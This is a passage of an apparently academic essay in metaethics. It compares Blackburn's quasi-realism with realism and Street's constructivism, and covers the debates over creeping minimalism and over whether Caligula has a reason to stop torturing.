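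The best reply is that the argument applies one standard of stability to me and another to Caligula. Ridge complains that Egan uses "stable" inconsistently, and the word could mean at least two things. A stable belief might be one that survives every change its owner would regard as an improvement, or one that survives every change that really would be an improvement. Caligula's love of torture is stable in the first sense, but I think it is unstable in the second, because learning to pity his victims would improve him. My own beliefs could be in the same position, since I may admire the wrong things and so never recognise some real improvement as one. So either of us could have a mistaken belief that is stable in the first sense, but neither of us could have one that is stable in the second.

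A quasi-realist still has to say what attitude I express when I admit that there may be improvements I would never recognise. I can't give an example, because if I could see that a change would be an improvement, I would recognise it as one. But some people who grew up among slave-owners were sure that they would still accept slavery after any improvement in their outlook. I think their standards of improvement were bad, and I have no reason to think that mine are free of similar defects. This doubt is general, like an author's belief that her book contains a mistake somewhere although she stands by each sentence. It seems to be as much humility as most people have about their deepest values, and it doesn't require me to take seriously the particular suggestion that Caligula is right.

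*Gibbardian Humility* (Lenman 2014) argues that we can tame Egan's worry by thinking about smugness as a vice and about the virtue opposed to it. This helps to separate two complaints. A person can be smug in how she argues, by refusing to listen or by assuming that critics have nothing to teach her, but no theory of moral judgement obliges her to do that. Egan's complaint is also about what she is able to think, which better manners wouldn't change. To answer that part, we still need the distinction between the two kinds of stability.

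### Wrong because it hurts them

Berker objects to the first step of Blackburn's argument on the grounds that depending on something is not the same as varying with it. In an example from *Quasi-Dependence*, an act is morally required if and only if it produces the most happiness, and a particular act does so. If it hadn't produced the most happiness, it wouldn't have been required, and if it hadn't been required, it wouldn't have produced the most happiness. Yet we would say only that it is required because it produces the most happiness, not that it produces the most happiness because it is required. Since both conditionals are true but only one of the "because" claims is, a conditional can't mean the same thing as a "because" claim. Blackburn's conditional therefore doesn't give the meaning of the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it, or of the claim that it is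 wrong because it hurts them.

Berker suggests a repair that appeals to the bases of our attitudes, meaning the reasons for which we hold them. If I say that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, I express disapproval of kicking dogs based on my belief that it hurts them. If I say that it is wrong because I disapprove of it, I express disapproval based on my belief that I disapprove. Blackburn can still call this second state of mind despicable and say that he isn't in it. On this version, he objects to people whose actual disapproval has the wrong basis, rather than to people whose disapproval would lapse in other circumstances.

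The repair has a problem with the other half of the *Euthyphro* question. A quasi-realist also wants to say "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." According to Berker, this has to mean that I disapprove of it because I believe it is wrong. But on the usual expressivist account, believing it is wrong just is disapproving of it. The sentence then means that I disapprove of kicking dogs because I disapprove of kicking dogs, which is clearly not what anyone means. Gibbard suggested to Berker that we should avoid the sentence and say instead that we disapprove because of the dog's pain. Berker replies that even if nobody ought to say the sentence, a quasi-realist must still explain what someone would mean by it.

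Baker thinks Berker's repair was mistaken from the start, because we often come to accept a general principle because of particular cases. Someone may base her disapproval of treating people as mere means partly on her disapproval of lying and theft, since the principle explains what is wrong with both. On Berker's proposal, she should then say that treating people as mere means is wrong because lying is wrong, but she thinks lying is wrong because it treats people as mere means.

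Baker instead explains the moral "because" by what people do with it. If a father says, "Louise, go to your room, because you told your brother to shut up", he is treating his order as an instance of a more general one, that Louise should go to her room whenever she talks to her family like that. He isn't describing a relation between two facts, since an order doesn't state a fact. Someone who says "Kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them" likewise treats the wrongness of kicking dogs as following from a more general principle against causing pain. Any expressivist who can explain how moral arguments work needs nothing more to explain this use of "because".

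Baker has to show that fitting something under a general principle can explain it, and uses an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. If you type 1, 2, 3 along a row of a calculator and then back again, you get 123321. Any row, column or diagonal typed forwards and then back gives a number divisible by 37. You could prove this by dividing all sixteen numbers by 37, but you would still wonder why it worked. A better proof uses the even spacing of the three digits. If the first digit is *a* and each step adds *d*, the number is 1221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), and 1221 is 37 × 33. This proof explains the result because it derives one property that all the numbers share from another. Baker thinks we want the same from moral explanations, because general principles help people to agree about new cases and make it harder for them to invent exceptions in their own favour.

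On this account, "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" implies a principle that whatever we disapprove of is wrong. Blackburn can reject that principle on moral grounds, since it would condemn anybody whom a prejudiced majority disliked. His first-order reading therefore survives Berker's objection, although he needs a better account of "because" than the one he gave. Baker's account of moral explanation does not by itself settle what "I disapprove because it is wrong" means, since that sentence explains somebody's attitude. A quasi-realist might read it as denying that the disapproval has an ulterior basis. Berker imagines a man who disapproves of kicking dogs only to please his wife, and it would be natural to deny that he disapproves of it because it's wrong. This reading avoids the circle, though it may not cover everything people mean by the sentence.

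### Is it a moral claim at all?

The remaining objection is that most people don't hear "it would be wrong even if we approved" as a moral claim. To support this, the philosopher Y. Sun asks us to imagine a community that, like ours, believes the answers to moral questions don't depend on what people think. A catastrophe then transforms its members' characters and reverses their views on every moral question. Sun expects us to agree that they would still hold that belief. If it were one of their moral views, it should have changed along with the rest.

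Blackburn's description of Ann and Ben partly explains this. Before the catastrophe, the community's members resembled Ben, and now they resemble Ann. They have changed their minds about which things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, but they still believe that some things are right or wrong in this way. A belief that general can survive many changes in the particular judgements that fall under it. So can the belief that we should treat like cases alike, which is a moral belief if anything is.

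Sun has a further argument that this explanation doesn't answer. We decide whether most features of an act matter morally by thinking about morality. Someone who changed her whole moral outlook might give up the view that an act is wrong if it kills an innocent person. But Sun thinks we need no moral reflection to dismiss the mere fact that people judge an act to be wrong. Realists can easily explain this difference because they think we believe in moral facts that our judgements don't create. Sun thinks quasi-realists can explain it only in an ad hoc way.

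The example of the guest with the shoes suggests that the difference is less sharp than Sun supposes. His hosts judge that wearing shoes indoors is wrong, and many of us would say that this is why it is wrong in their house. We say so because we think he owes his hosts some respect, which is a moral view. So we let people's judgements make a difference here, and we use moral reasoning to decide that they should. Perhaps we so quickly dismiss the idea that judgements could make kicking dogs right or wrong because that moral question is easy. But a realist will say that in both cases there is a fact about what matters, which reflection helps us discover, and that this is what people mean when they call morality independent of us. Blackburn can also say that there is such a fact, and mean it, because he takes "fact" in the same undemanding way as "true".

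## If everyone may say "true" and "reason", what separates an expressivist from a realist?

Blackburn's undemanding use of "fact" makes it hard to say what he denies. Philosophers used to tell expressivists and realists apart by what each side was willing to say. Realists said that there were moral truths and facts, and that moral judgements were beliefs that represented the world. Expressivists denied all of this. Quasi-realists now accept most or all of it, because they think it commits them to very little. This is the creeping minimalism that Dreier described in a 2004 article.

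### From "true" to "reason"

Suppose Shanna, Guardo's imaginary realist, wants to find a sentence about torture that she accepts and a quasi-realist rejects. They agree that torture is wrong, so she tries "It is true that torture is wrong." The quasi-realist accepts the schema that "p" is true if and only if p, so he accepts her sentence too. An older expressivist could have replied that moral sentences express attitudes and are therefore neither true nor false, but a minimalist can't contrast expressing an attitude with being true or false.

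*Creeping Minimalism and Subject Matter* (Simpson 2020) takes Paul Horwich's version of minimalism as its model. On that version, no further property makes all true things true. "Grass is green" is true because grass is green, and any explanation that cites the truth of the sentence could cite the colour of the grass instead.

Shanna next suggests that her judgement about torture is a belief and the quasi-realist's is only an attitude. But minimalists also hold that a sentence expresses the belief that p if and only if it means that p. No expressivist denies that "torture is wrong" means that torture is wrong, so anyone who sincerely says it expresses that belief. Some minimalists add that the sentence must be declarative and that there must be standards for when to assert it. Moral sentences meet both conditions, since they are declarative and we criticise people who make moral accusations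 without grounds. The quasi-realist still thinks the judgement is a practical attitude, but no longer thinks this stops it from being a belief.

Shanna can't use facts and properties to distinguish her view from the quasi-realist's either. It is a fact that p if and only if p, and a thing has the property of being F if and only if it is F. Torture is wrong, so it is a fact that torture is wrong, and torture has the property of being wrong. So the quasi-realist can't say that Shanna believes in moral facts and he doesn't.

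That leaves representation as a possible difference. Shanna says that her moral judgements represent the world as being a certain way. According to Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, Blackburn at first resisted minimalism about representation but later accepted it. On that view, a sentence represents torture as wrong if and only if it means that torture is wrong, so moral sentences represent things too. Simpson also notes that in 2015 Blackburn repeated the three theses by which the philosopher Richard Boyd had defined his moral realism, exactly as Boyd had stated them, and wrote, "I agree to all these claims."

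The same thing happens with "reason". The prisoner's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop if and only if it counts in favour of his stopping. A quasi-realist like Gibbard can already judge that it does, by planning for the case of being Caligula, so he can also say that the pain is a reason, that this is true, and that it is a fact about Caligula. He can even say that the pain stands in the relation of being a reason for stopping, so belief in this relation is not unique to realists, though Shanna might have hoped it was. The schema leaves open whether the pain counts in favour of stopping, so someone who thinks it doesn't can accept the schema too.

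Shanna may protest that she means something weightier by these words. A thorough minimalist replies that there is nothing weightier to mean, because the schemas give the words' ordinary meanings. Expressivists could avoid the problem by giving up minimalism, or by accepting it for "true" and "fact" but not for "belief" and "represents". Lu's *The Failures of Mainstream Solutions to the Problem of Creeping Minimalism* sorts the possible responses this way and notes that most published solutions accept minimalism about everything and look elsewhere for what separates expressivists from realists. Dreier thought this was a problem for anyone who wants to understand what metaethicists are arguing about. Blackburn has sometimes claimed that it is a problem for the realist, because minimalism leaves realism with no content of its own.

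### One belief, explained twice

Dreier's solution starts from sentences about what people say and believe, such as "Edith said that abortion is wrong." Another example is "The magistrate who tried the vendetta killer believes that the killing was wrong." Even someone who approves of vendettas can accept this, because it is a claim about the magistrate. Dreier would ask each side to complete the sentence "Its being the case that the magistrate believes the killing was wrong consists in nothing more than..."

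Shanna mentions wrongness in her answer. She says the magistrate stands in a certain relation to the killing and to the property of being wrong. For example, the magistrate might have a concept that picks out that property and apply the concept to the killing.

The quasi-realist says that the magistrate disapproves of the killing. She is angry with the killer, ready to blame him, and would feel guilty if she had done the same. So far, he has described her attitude without mentioning wrongness. He also says that her belief represents the killing as wrong, and that the killing has the property of being wrong. But he thinks these claims follow from what he has already said about her state of mind and the killing, while Shanna needs the property to say what the belief is.

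Dreier is asking what the belief consists in, not how the magistrate came to have it, just as we can ask what being married consists in without asking how a couple met. Shanna and the quasi-realist might agree that the magistrate learned to condemn revenge from her grandmother, and even about how natural selection prepared humans to learn such things, but they would still complete Dreier's sentence differently.

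Minimalism doesn't remove this difference, because a person can accept that a property exists without giving it any particular role in an explanation. Simpson connects this with Blackburn's remark that what defines a philosopher's position is "not what you end up saying, but how you get to say it". If Dreier is right, a realist and a quasi-realist could agree on every moral question, including whether torture would be wrong if everyone liked it, and still disagree about what it is to make a moral judgement.

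### What is Caligula's false belief a relation to?

Matthew Chrisman objected in 2008 that Dreier's account of realism works only for true beliefs. Suppose Caligula believes torture is permissible. Shanna thinks there is no fact that torture is permissible, so she can't say that his belief consists in a relation to that fact. But his belief seems to be of the same kind as the magistrate's, and a realist will want to explain both in the same way.

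Shanna can avoid this by talking about properties instead of facts. She can say that Caligula has a concept that picks out the property of being permissible, and that he wrongly applies it to torture. This works only if there is such a property, which creates trouble for error theorists. They agree with realists that moral judgements are attempts to describe moral facts, but think these attempts always fail because there are no such facts. An error theorist who explains the magistrate's belief by citing wrongness has to accept that wrongness is a property, though one that nothing has. According to Simpson, the error theorist Jonas Olson accepts this, but his fellow error theorist Bart Streumer does not. By Dreier's test, Streumer would therefore count as an expressivist, although he thinks moral judgements are attempts at description.

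Beliefs about other subjects raise the same difficulty. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier believed in a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. His belief was an attempt to describe the solar system, even though there was no planet for the belief to relate him to. People also have beliefs about witches, and we can explain these beliefs without supposing that there is a property of being a witch that nobody has. Some philosophers say that a belief is a relation to a proposition made up of concepts, and that a concept can exist without a matching property. Simpson concludes that we should be able to say that a belief represents something without first settling what exists.

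He therefore draws the line between expressivists and what he calls representationalists, who include most realists and error theorists. Representationalists think "wrong" means what it does because we use it to represent things as wrong, whereas expressivists think it has that meaning because we use it to express attitudes or plans. Expressivists agree that the word also represents things as wrong, but regard this as a trivial consequence of what it means.

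Chrisman argued that appealing to representation wouldn't help separate expressivists from realists, because minimalists must admit that moral judgements represent things. Simpson replies that minimalists can admit this and still deny that it explains what the judgements mean. He also counts people as representationalists if they avoid the word "represent" but use a notion that could plausibly replace it. They might say, for example, that "wrong" gets its meaning by tracking wrongness, roughly as a thermometer reading tracks temperature. If Simpson's account is right, the expressivist's main dispute is about the nature of moral thought, and Shanna and Streumer are on the same side of it.

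Dreier has replied that his test still separates realists from everyone else, since error theorists aren't realists. This is a reasonable defence if we only want to know who is a realist, but the test is less helpful for understanding expressivism, because it groups Blackburn, who says that many moral claims are true, with Streumer, who thinks that none are.

Chrisman preferred to say that realists treat "torture is wrong" as a premise in reasoning about what the world is like, while expressivists treat it as a premise in reasoning about what to do. Christine Tiefensee objected in 2016 that a minimalist expressivist can also say that "torture is wrong" gives us knowledge of the world. She raised a similar objection to distinguishing the two sides with Michael Williams's proposal, which explains a word by the inferences it permits, the circumstances in which people may use it, and what it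 is for. A realist might say that "wrong" is for keeping track of wrongness. But a quasi-realist can say that a good magistrate keeps track of wrongness too, in the sense that she condemns a killing because she judges such things well, and would not condemn it if it weren't wrong.

Simpson answers both objections the same way. The quasi-realist can agree that moral claims give us knowledge and that good judges track what is wrong, provided he denies that this is why moral words mean what they do. Simpson is less optimistic about Huw Price's idea that some words are causally connected to the things they stand for. Tiefensee points out that many realists don't think we perceive goodness through a special moral sense. If instead goodness causes our judgements only because it is identical to some natural property, a quasi-realist can accept this too, as a moral view about what goodness consists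 in. Simpson agrees with her that a causal connection alone doesn't separate the two sides.

### Torture and furniture

Most quasi-realists want to be expressivists about morality without being expressivists about chairs. Minimalism about representation makes this harder. If "chair" represents chairs only because it means what it does, then the fact that it represents chairs can't explain its meaning. The same goes for every other word, so a minimalist seems to be an expressivist about everything. In 2018, Dreier raised this worry about solutions like Simpson's.

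Simpson thinks minimalists can still use tracking to explain the meaning of "chair". Chairs cause us to use the word, and this may be part of why it means what it does. Minimalists can say this as long as they don't add that representing something just is tracking it. They can then say that "wrong" gets its meaning from the attitudes it expresses instead.

In his 2020 paper, Simpson proposes testing instead whether we need to mention the subject matter of moral judgements to explain what they mean. To explain what Le Verrier believed, we would naturally mention Vulcan, which we can do without supposing that it exists. Shanna and Streumer would both mention wrongness to explain the magistrate's belief, although Streumer thinks nothing is wrong. An expressivist would mention only the killing and her attitude to it. If this test works, it classifies error theorists correctly without implying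 that they believe in strange properties. Simpson also thinks it works for expressivists about other subjects, such as causation.

Golub argues in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* that if we assume minimalism, no test of this kind can separate quasi-realists from realists. Suppose we define realists about morality as those who explain moral meaning by representation, understood as a general relation between words and the world. Minimalists reject such explanations for every subject, so by this definition they can't be realists about chairs either. The definition therefore doesn't help them say what is special about morality.

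Suppose we define realists as people who explain moral meaning by causal tracking. This definition allows minimalists to be realists about chairs, but it excludes many of the best-known moral realists. David Enoch, for example, thinks moral facts don't cause anything. On his view, our use of "wrong" can't be a response to wrongness in the way that our use of "chair" is to chairs, so he would not count as a realist. Neither would Shanna, if she agrees with him.

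Golub considers whether someone could count as a realist by giving either a tracking explanation or some other explanation that doesn't involve causes. One suggestion is that certain properties are so fundamental that our words naturally come to refer to them, as if the properties were magnets. Enoch's own suggestion starts with the rules for using moral words, such as the rule that someone who believes an act is wrong should intend to avoid it. He thinks these rules make most sense if "wrong" refers to wrongness, and adds that evolution gave us values that happen to fit the moral facts reasonably well. Golub replies that both suggestions treat reference as a substantial relation between words and properties, and minimalists don't believe in such a relation.

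Golub concludes that an expressivist who accepts minimalism can be a full realist rather than a quasi-realist. He welcomes this result because expressivism explains why moral judgements guide action, and realism accommodates our belief that they can be objectively true. If minimalism lets us have both, he thinks we should use it to reconcile the two views instead of looking for a way to distinguish them.

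Golub's argument depends on the strict requirement that a definition of realism let a minimalist be a realist about some subjects and a quasi-realist about others. A quasi-realist can reasonably want such a definition, but Enoch and Gibbard can have different views even if nobody finds one. Enoch explains the magistrate's belief by a relation to wrongness, and Gibbard explains it by her plans. Golub accepts that explanations like these conflict, but argues that a minimalist would also reject Enoch's kind of explanation for beliefs about chairs, so rejecting it for moral beliefs isn't a distinctive view about morality.

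But Gibbard also has a distinctive positive explanation. He thinks "wrong" gets its meaning from its connection with planning, and he doesn't say this about "chair". He can therefore distinguish his view of morality both from his view of furniture and from Enoch's view of morality, even if no single definition of "realist" does both. The same reply supports the test based on subject matter. Enoch may find it hard to explain how a property that causes nothing is involved in the magistrate's belief. If he can't, that counts against his account of the belief, but his account still differs from Gibbard's.

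### Do both sides have to accept the line?

In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier no longer looks for a single correct way to distinguish quasi-realists from realists. He surveys several and suggests that different ones are best for different purposes. His original test is good enough for someone who wants to know which philosophers think moral properties help to explain moral thought. For someone who wants to know what sort of mental state the magistrate is in, asking whether the explanation has to involve representation is more useful. If Dreier is right, these tests needn't compete, even when they classify Streumer differently.

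Köhler (2021) argues that philosophers have used "quasi-realism" for two projects, only one of which is metaethical. He calls that one conciliatory expressivism, and says that quasi-realism proper is a first-order view. If Köhler is right, a philosopher can be a quasi-realist in the proper sense because of their views about right and wrong, and we shouldn't expect to learn from those views whether they are an expressivist.

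In *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, Akhlaghi (2023) argues that philosophers have confused two problems. The first is what difference remains between realists and expressivists if minimalism is correct. Golub and Tiefensee address this problem. The second is how the two views differ if we assume only that expressivists can adopt minimalism while realists reject it. Akhlaghi thinks the second problem is more serious, because a realist can escape the first by denying minimalism but can't deny that some of her opponents are minimalists.

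Many minimalists claim that they can't make sense of a weighty notion of truth, so they can't accept a description on which realists believe in moral truths in a weighty sense and expressivists believe in them only in the minimal sense. Akhlaghi argues that some realists won't accept Dreier's description either. William FitzPatrick and Terence Cuneo, for example, think that a more demanding view of truth or facts is part of what separates them from expressivists. They would say that a dispute about the meaning of moral words leaves out much of what matters to them. If Akhlaghi is right, no description of the difference can satisfy everyone.

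It isn't clear that anybody needs to state what separates them, and Akhlaghi leaves this question open. A materialist might say that he can't understand talk about immaterial souls. He may then refuse to say that his religious neighbour believes in souls and he doesn't, because he doesn't think "believes in souls" describes a possible belief. The two still have different views, and their friends can tell them apart.

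Minimalists may understand their opponents better than they admit. Simpson compares them to a behaviourist, who thinks mental states are just patterns of behaviour. When a dualist tells him that mental states are more than behaviour, he understands her and thinks she is wrong. He doesn't take her to mean that behaviour is more than behaviour. Similarly, a minimalist can understand the claim that wrongness causes us to use the word "wrong", even if he thinks this isn't what "represents" means and that the claim is false.

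FitzPatrick's complaint doesn't show that Dreier's test fails to tell the two sides apart, since a test can distinguish two views without identifying what matters most about either. A harder case for the test is a realist who thinks that her realism involves no claim about the meaning of moral words, a view that Akhlaghi mentions some realists take. Such a realist could believe in moral facts of the most robust kind and accept everything an expressivist says about the magistrate's belief. Her position would be very strange, since it would be unclear how anybody's moral judgements managed to be about those facts, but Dreier's test would not distinguish her from Blackburn. The test compares accounts of moral judgement, and a philosopher's account of moral judgement may not settle what else she believes in.

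### What if "because" is undemanding too?

Lu objects more generally that explanation can't stop minimalism from spreading, because we can be minimalists about explanation too. Lu thinks that anyone who offers a solution within minimalism has to give a minimal reading of all the notions that matter to it. A minimal notion of explanation would include only what we take for granted in every kind of explanation, which Lu argues is very little.

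An explanation doesn't have to come before what it explains. Alan is a bachelor because he is unmarried, but he didn't become unmarried first. An explanation also doesn't have to contain more information than what it explains. The truth of A and the truth of B together explain why "A and B" is true, without containing anything extra. Two things may even explain each other. Lu's reply gives the example of a flagpole in the sun. The pole's height explains the length of its shadow by the laws of optics, and Lu suggests that the shadow's length and the sun's angle also explain the pole's height mathematically.

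Lu concludes that solutions like Dreier's fail once we understand explanation in this minimal way, and extends the criticism to Jamin Asay's suggestion that moral claims differ from others in what makes them true. If "because" requires so little, a quasi-realist could perhaps say that the magistrate's belief is about wrongness because it represents the killing as wrong, which under Dreier's test only a realist was supposed to say. If Lu is right, an expressivist who is a minimalist about everything can no longer distinguish his view from a realist's.

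The flagpole doesn't show that explanation is as undemanding as this. We can use the shadow to work out that the pole is ten metres high, but if someone asks why it is that high, we would talk about whoever built it, not about the length of its shadow. In Baker's calculator example, likewise, two proofs established the same result but only one explained it. People ordinarily distinguish showing that something is so from explaining why it is so, and a minimal notion of explanation should keep this distinction if it is meant to capture what people take for granted.

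Even if Lu is right about how little "because" requires, it doesn't follow that everyone can accept the same explanations. Minimalism about explanation doesn't make every explanation a good one, just as minimalism about truth doesn't make every sentence true. Answering Dreier's question also requires a complete account of what the magistrate's belief consists in. A quasi-realist might agree, in some very thin sense, that her belief is about wrongness because it represents the killing as wrong. But he would still claim that a complete account of her belief could leave this out and mention only her disapproval and what goes with it. Shanna would say that such an account was incomplete. They can't both be right, however little "because" means, and the quasi-realist couldn't agree with her without giving up his theory of moral judgement.

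This difference may not give expressivists every advantage they hoped for. Blackburn says that his view doesn't need a separate realm of values to which we somehow respond. But Simpson tries only to tell expressivists apart from their rivals, and he calls it much more difficult to show that they keep their advantages over those rivals. For example, a quasi-realist who says that the magistrate knows the killing was wrong may still have to explain why her moral beliefs are so often true. The quasi-realist can say what her belief is without mentioning wrongness, but this alone doesn't explain her reliability.

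Shanna and a quasi-realist can both say that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing, that this is true, and that it would be true whatever he cared about. She therefore couldn't find the difference between them by trying one sentence about torture after another. To tell them apart, we have to ask what it is to judge that he has a reason, and whether the answer has to mention reasons themselves or only the attitudes of the person judging. It is less clear whether this question also separates Blackburn from Street, because Street's account of what makes something a reason doesn't by itself settle what it is to judge that something is one.

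## Do Street and Blackburn contradict each other about the agent's reasons?

Street and Blackburn agree about Caligula more than one might expect from their theories. Both condemn him, both can say that the rest of us have reason to stop him, and neither needs to accuse him of bad logic. The table lists six things people might mean by calling him mistaken, with each philosopher's answer. "Open" means that the philosopher's theory allows more than one answer.

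| Sentence | Street | Blackburn |
|---|---|---|
| What he does is wrong. | Yes, in the sense that morality condemns it | Yes |
| We have reason to stop him. | Yes, because of what we value | Yes |
| He has reason to stop. | No | Open |
| He is mistaken about his reasons. | No | Open, but the answer must match the one above |
| He is irrational. | No | He needn't say so |
| His acts would be wrong even if we all approved of them. | Open, because the sentence has several readings | Yes, as a moral claim |

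Street's first answer comes from "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It" (2016), her reply to the legal theorist Ronald Dworkin. As Hull notes in *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism*, she accepts there as a "conceptual truth" that there is a moral objection to torturing children. Hull distinguishes two senses in which we can call morality independent of our attitudes. It may be about other people's interests as well as our own, or it may be right for everybody, whatever they feel. Street can accept the first and say that anyone who knows what morality is about can see that it condemns Caligula, but she denies that it therefore gives him a reason.

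Blackburn's answers are open because his theory explains what we are doing when we judge Caligula without telling us which judgement to make. In his reply to Street, he calls a man who rejects sympathy a monster or a poser, but doesn't say whether such a man has reason to change. The magistrate and her clerk, who disagreed about the vendetta killer's reasons, could both accept Blackburn's theory. Suppose Blackburn sides with the clerk and says the prisoner's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop, whatever Caligula cares about. Street says it isn't. Their answers sound contradictory, but they might be using "reason" in different senses.

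### What each could grant in the other's words

A detective says a burglar had no reason to stay at home on the night of the crime, because the owners were away and the alarm was broken. The burglar's mother says he had every reason to stay at home. They don't contradict each other if the detective means that nothing in the burglar's plans favoured staying in, and the mother means that he ought not to have gone.

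If Street and Blackburn are like these two, their disagreement should disappear when they stop using the word "reason". Blackburn can grant that nothing in Caligula's outlook favours mercy, and that Caligula could deliberate faultlessly for the rest of his life without finding anything that did. Street can grant that we want him to stop, and that most of us would plan to stop if we were going to be in his position. Neither has to give up any part of their theory to say these things.

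But Street seems to mean more than the detective does. She says that something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the agent's standpoint, so her definition uses the word it defines. If "is a reason" simply meant "withstands scrutiny from the agent's standpoint", the judgement being scrutinised would itself be about what withstands scrutiny, and so would the judgement inside that one, and so on. Street's account therefore works only if we already understand what it is to judge something to be a reason.

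Berker's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, notes that Street equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it, and that she thinks such judgements by their nature motivate people. Caligula makes such judgements about torture and Blackburn makes them about kindness, so they appear to apply the same concept of a reason to different things.

The detective can also allow that the burglar's mother is talking about something else. Street can't say that Blackburn is talking about something else, because she means to explain all the considerations that count in favour of anyone's doing anything. If nothing the burglar valued favoured staying at home, Street would have to say that his mother was wrong.

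It is less clear what Street is doing when she judges somebody else's reasons. If I judge that I have reason to catch a train, the judgement motivates me to go to the station. But if I accept her view and judge that Caligula has reason to torture, the judgement presumably doesn't motivate me to help him. Perhaps judgements about other people's reasons are detached descriptions, like the detective's. Yet Street suggested that we might say "Go for it" to the ideally coherent anorexic, which sounds more like advice.

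Schwartz and Velasco (2019) think constructivism's status as a theory is so unclear mainly because constructivists haven't explained what words like "reason" and "ought" mean. They warn that when constructivists do explain this, their view might turn into some other well-known one. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, also argues that Street needs to give a theory of what these words mean. If she chooses the detective's meaning, she and Blackburn may both be right about Caligula. She would then have to add that there are no reasons in the mother's sense, and Blackburn would deny that.

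Surveys of ordinary speakers don't settle which meaning is the usual one. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) describes experiments in which people consider a disagreement and say whether one side must be mistaken. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, most participants classed the acceptability of early abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. These results count against the assumption that people always think one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong. However, the participants were judging whether acts are acceptable, not whether someone who is content to rob banks has a reason to stop.

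So the verbal diagnosis explains part of the dispute, but it leaves open whether the prisoner's pain counts in favour of Caligula's stopping even though nothing Caligula values makes it count.

### Is Street making a normative claim?

Blackburn can treat this as an ordinary normative question. He thinks that saying wrongness depends on our approval means taking a moral position, and he can say something similar about reasons. "A person's reasons depend on that person's own values" would then be a view about what we should count as a reason for what, like "A person's duties depend on his promises". Blackburn could reject it because it lets cruel people off too lightly. Paul Bloomfield attributes to him the general view that all questions about ethics are questions within ethics.

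Street would probably answer that she is saying what being a reason consists in, not recommending that we count some things as reasons and ignore others. In 2010 she described her project as "an exercise in descriptive philosophical analysis". She says it relies only on our sense of what is recognisably valuing.

Berker thinks this isn't enough to establish Street's conclusion. His reconstruction of her argument, applied to the traveller who must get to Rome, has four steps.

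1. If the traveller judges that she must get to Rome immediately and knows that only a plane will get her there, she can't, in full awareness, judge that she has no reason to board one.
2. If only a plane will get her there, then by her own lights she has a reason to board one, even if she doesn't know it.
3. So the judgement that she has a reason to board a plane withstands scrutiny from her standpoint.
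4. So she has a reason to board a plane.

Berker allows that the first three steps may be conceptual truths. He uses judgements about another person to show that the fourth needs more. Suppose the magistrate judges that Caligula must free his prisoner immediately, and the only way to do so is to unlock the cell. Her judgement that Caligula has a reason to unlock it then withstands scrutiny from her standpoint. It doesn't follow that he has such a reason, and Street would readily agree.

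We can therefore move from "by her lights" to "it is so" only when someone is judging her own reasons. Street needs to justify treating this case differently, and Berker thinks she has to rely on a normative intuition that a person's own outlook settles what that person has reason to do. He doesn't say that the intuition is false. Like Greif, he doubts that Street can justify prioritising deeper judgements without a substantive norm. Street argues that we should identify an agent with her strongest and most central values, but Berker thinks it takes another normative intuition to get from who someone is to what she has reason to do.

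Preference utilitarians think that we ought to do whatever best satisfies people's preferences, so they too make what we ought to do depend on attitudes. But a realist could be a preference utilitarian, and think it an independent fact that preferences matter in this way. A realist could also think it an independent fact that all of us ought to follow our own deepest values, and she would then agree with Street about Caligula. To distinguish her own view from this kind of realism, Street has to deny that "reasons depend on the agent's values" is itself a normative truth that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are.

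She could deny that it is a normative truth, but then she faces Berker's objection to the fourth step. Or she could accept that it is one and say that it depends on attitudes too. Berker notes that this leads to an endless series, in which Caligula's having no reason to stop depends on his attitudes, that dependence depends on some attitude, and so on. The series may be harmless, since the same attitude might support many of its levels. But it isn't obvious which of Caligula's attitudes would do this, because he may never have wondered what reasons depend on.

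By 2016, Street had chosen the second option. According to Guardo, she treats constructivism itself as a judgement about practical reasons, so she needed her claim that it follows from every standpoint.

*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on a draft of the 2016 article, discusses a hypothetical case in which Dworkin judges that something is a reason for him, and that it would still be one even if he came to judge otherwise and that later judgement withstood scrutiny from all his other judgements. If his original judgement fits with everything else he believes about reasons, Street's own test seems to support a realist conclusion. Street replies that it can't fit, because Dworkin will face the Darwinian Dilemma as soon as he asks where his values came from.

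Blackburn could also make Dworkin's judgement that a prisoner's pain is a reason for him to hold back, and would still be one if he turned into Caligula. Street has to show that this judgement also fails when he asks where his values came from. But Blackburn already accepts that evolution and culture gave him his sympathy. He takes the judgement to express an attitude towards becoming cruel, and learning where an attitude came from doesn't by itself give him a reason to abandon it. Her argument works against him only if calling a reason independent puts him in the same dilemma as the realist, and he denies that it does.

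Even if Street is only describing what reasons are, her description has consequences others can dispute. Suppose a legal theorist says that to owe a debt is to have signed an agreement, and a judge orders a man to repay money he borrowed on a handshake. The theorist is defining debt and the judge is deciding a case, but they disagree about whether this man owes anything. Street's theory likewise implies that Caligula has no reason to stop, so a quasi-realist who says he has one contradicts her.

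Blackburn's theory has no such consequence. Expressivists usually answer the charge that they revise ordinary morality by saying that their account of moral judgement is independent of normative ethics. In *Expressivism and moral independence*, Salinger assesses this defence by distinguishing several senses of "independent". Dreier, who wrote about the subject in *Meta‐Ethics and Normative Commitment* (2002), is among the philosophers who think that a metaethical position can be morally neutral. If expressivism is neutral in this way, Blackburn's theory gives him no argument that Caligula has a reason. He has to argue for this on moral grounds, for example by saying that the pain is just as bad for the prisoner whatever his torturer likes.

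Street doesn't have to accept that argument. She can agree about how bad the pain is for the prisoner and still ask why that gives Caligula a reason. Calling her claim normative therefore lets Blackburn argue against it as he would against any other moral view he rejects, but doesn't refute it.

### Changing Caligula and changing the judge

In the same handout, Berker complains that Street doesn't distinguish two meanings of "judgement", the act of judging and what is judged to be so. The distinction matters because Blackburn's theory uses attitudes to explain the act, while Street's uses them to explain what would make the thing judged true.

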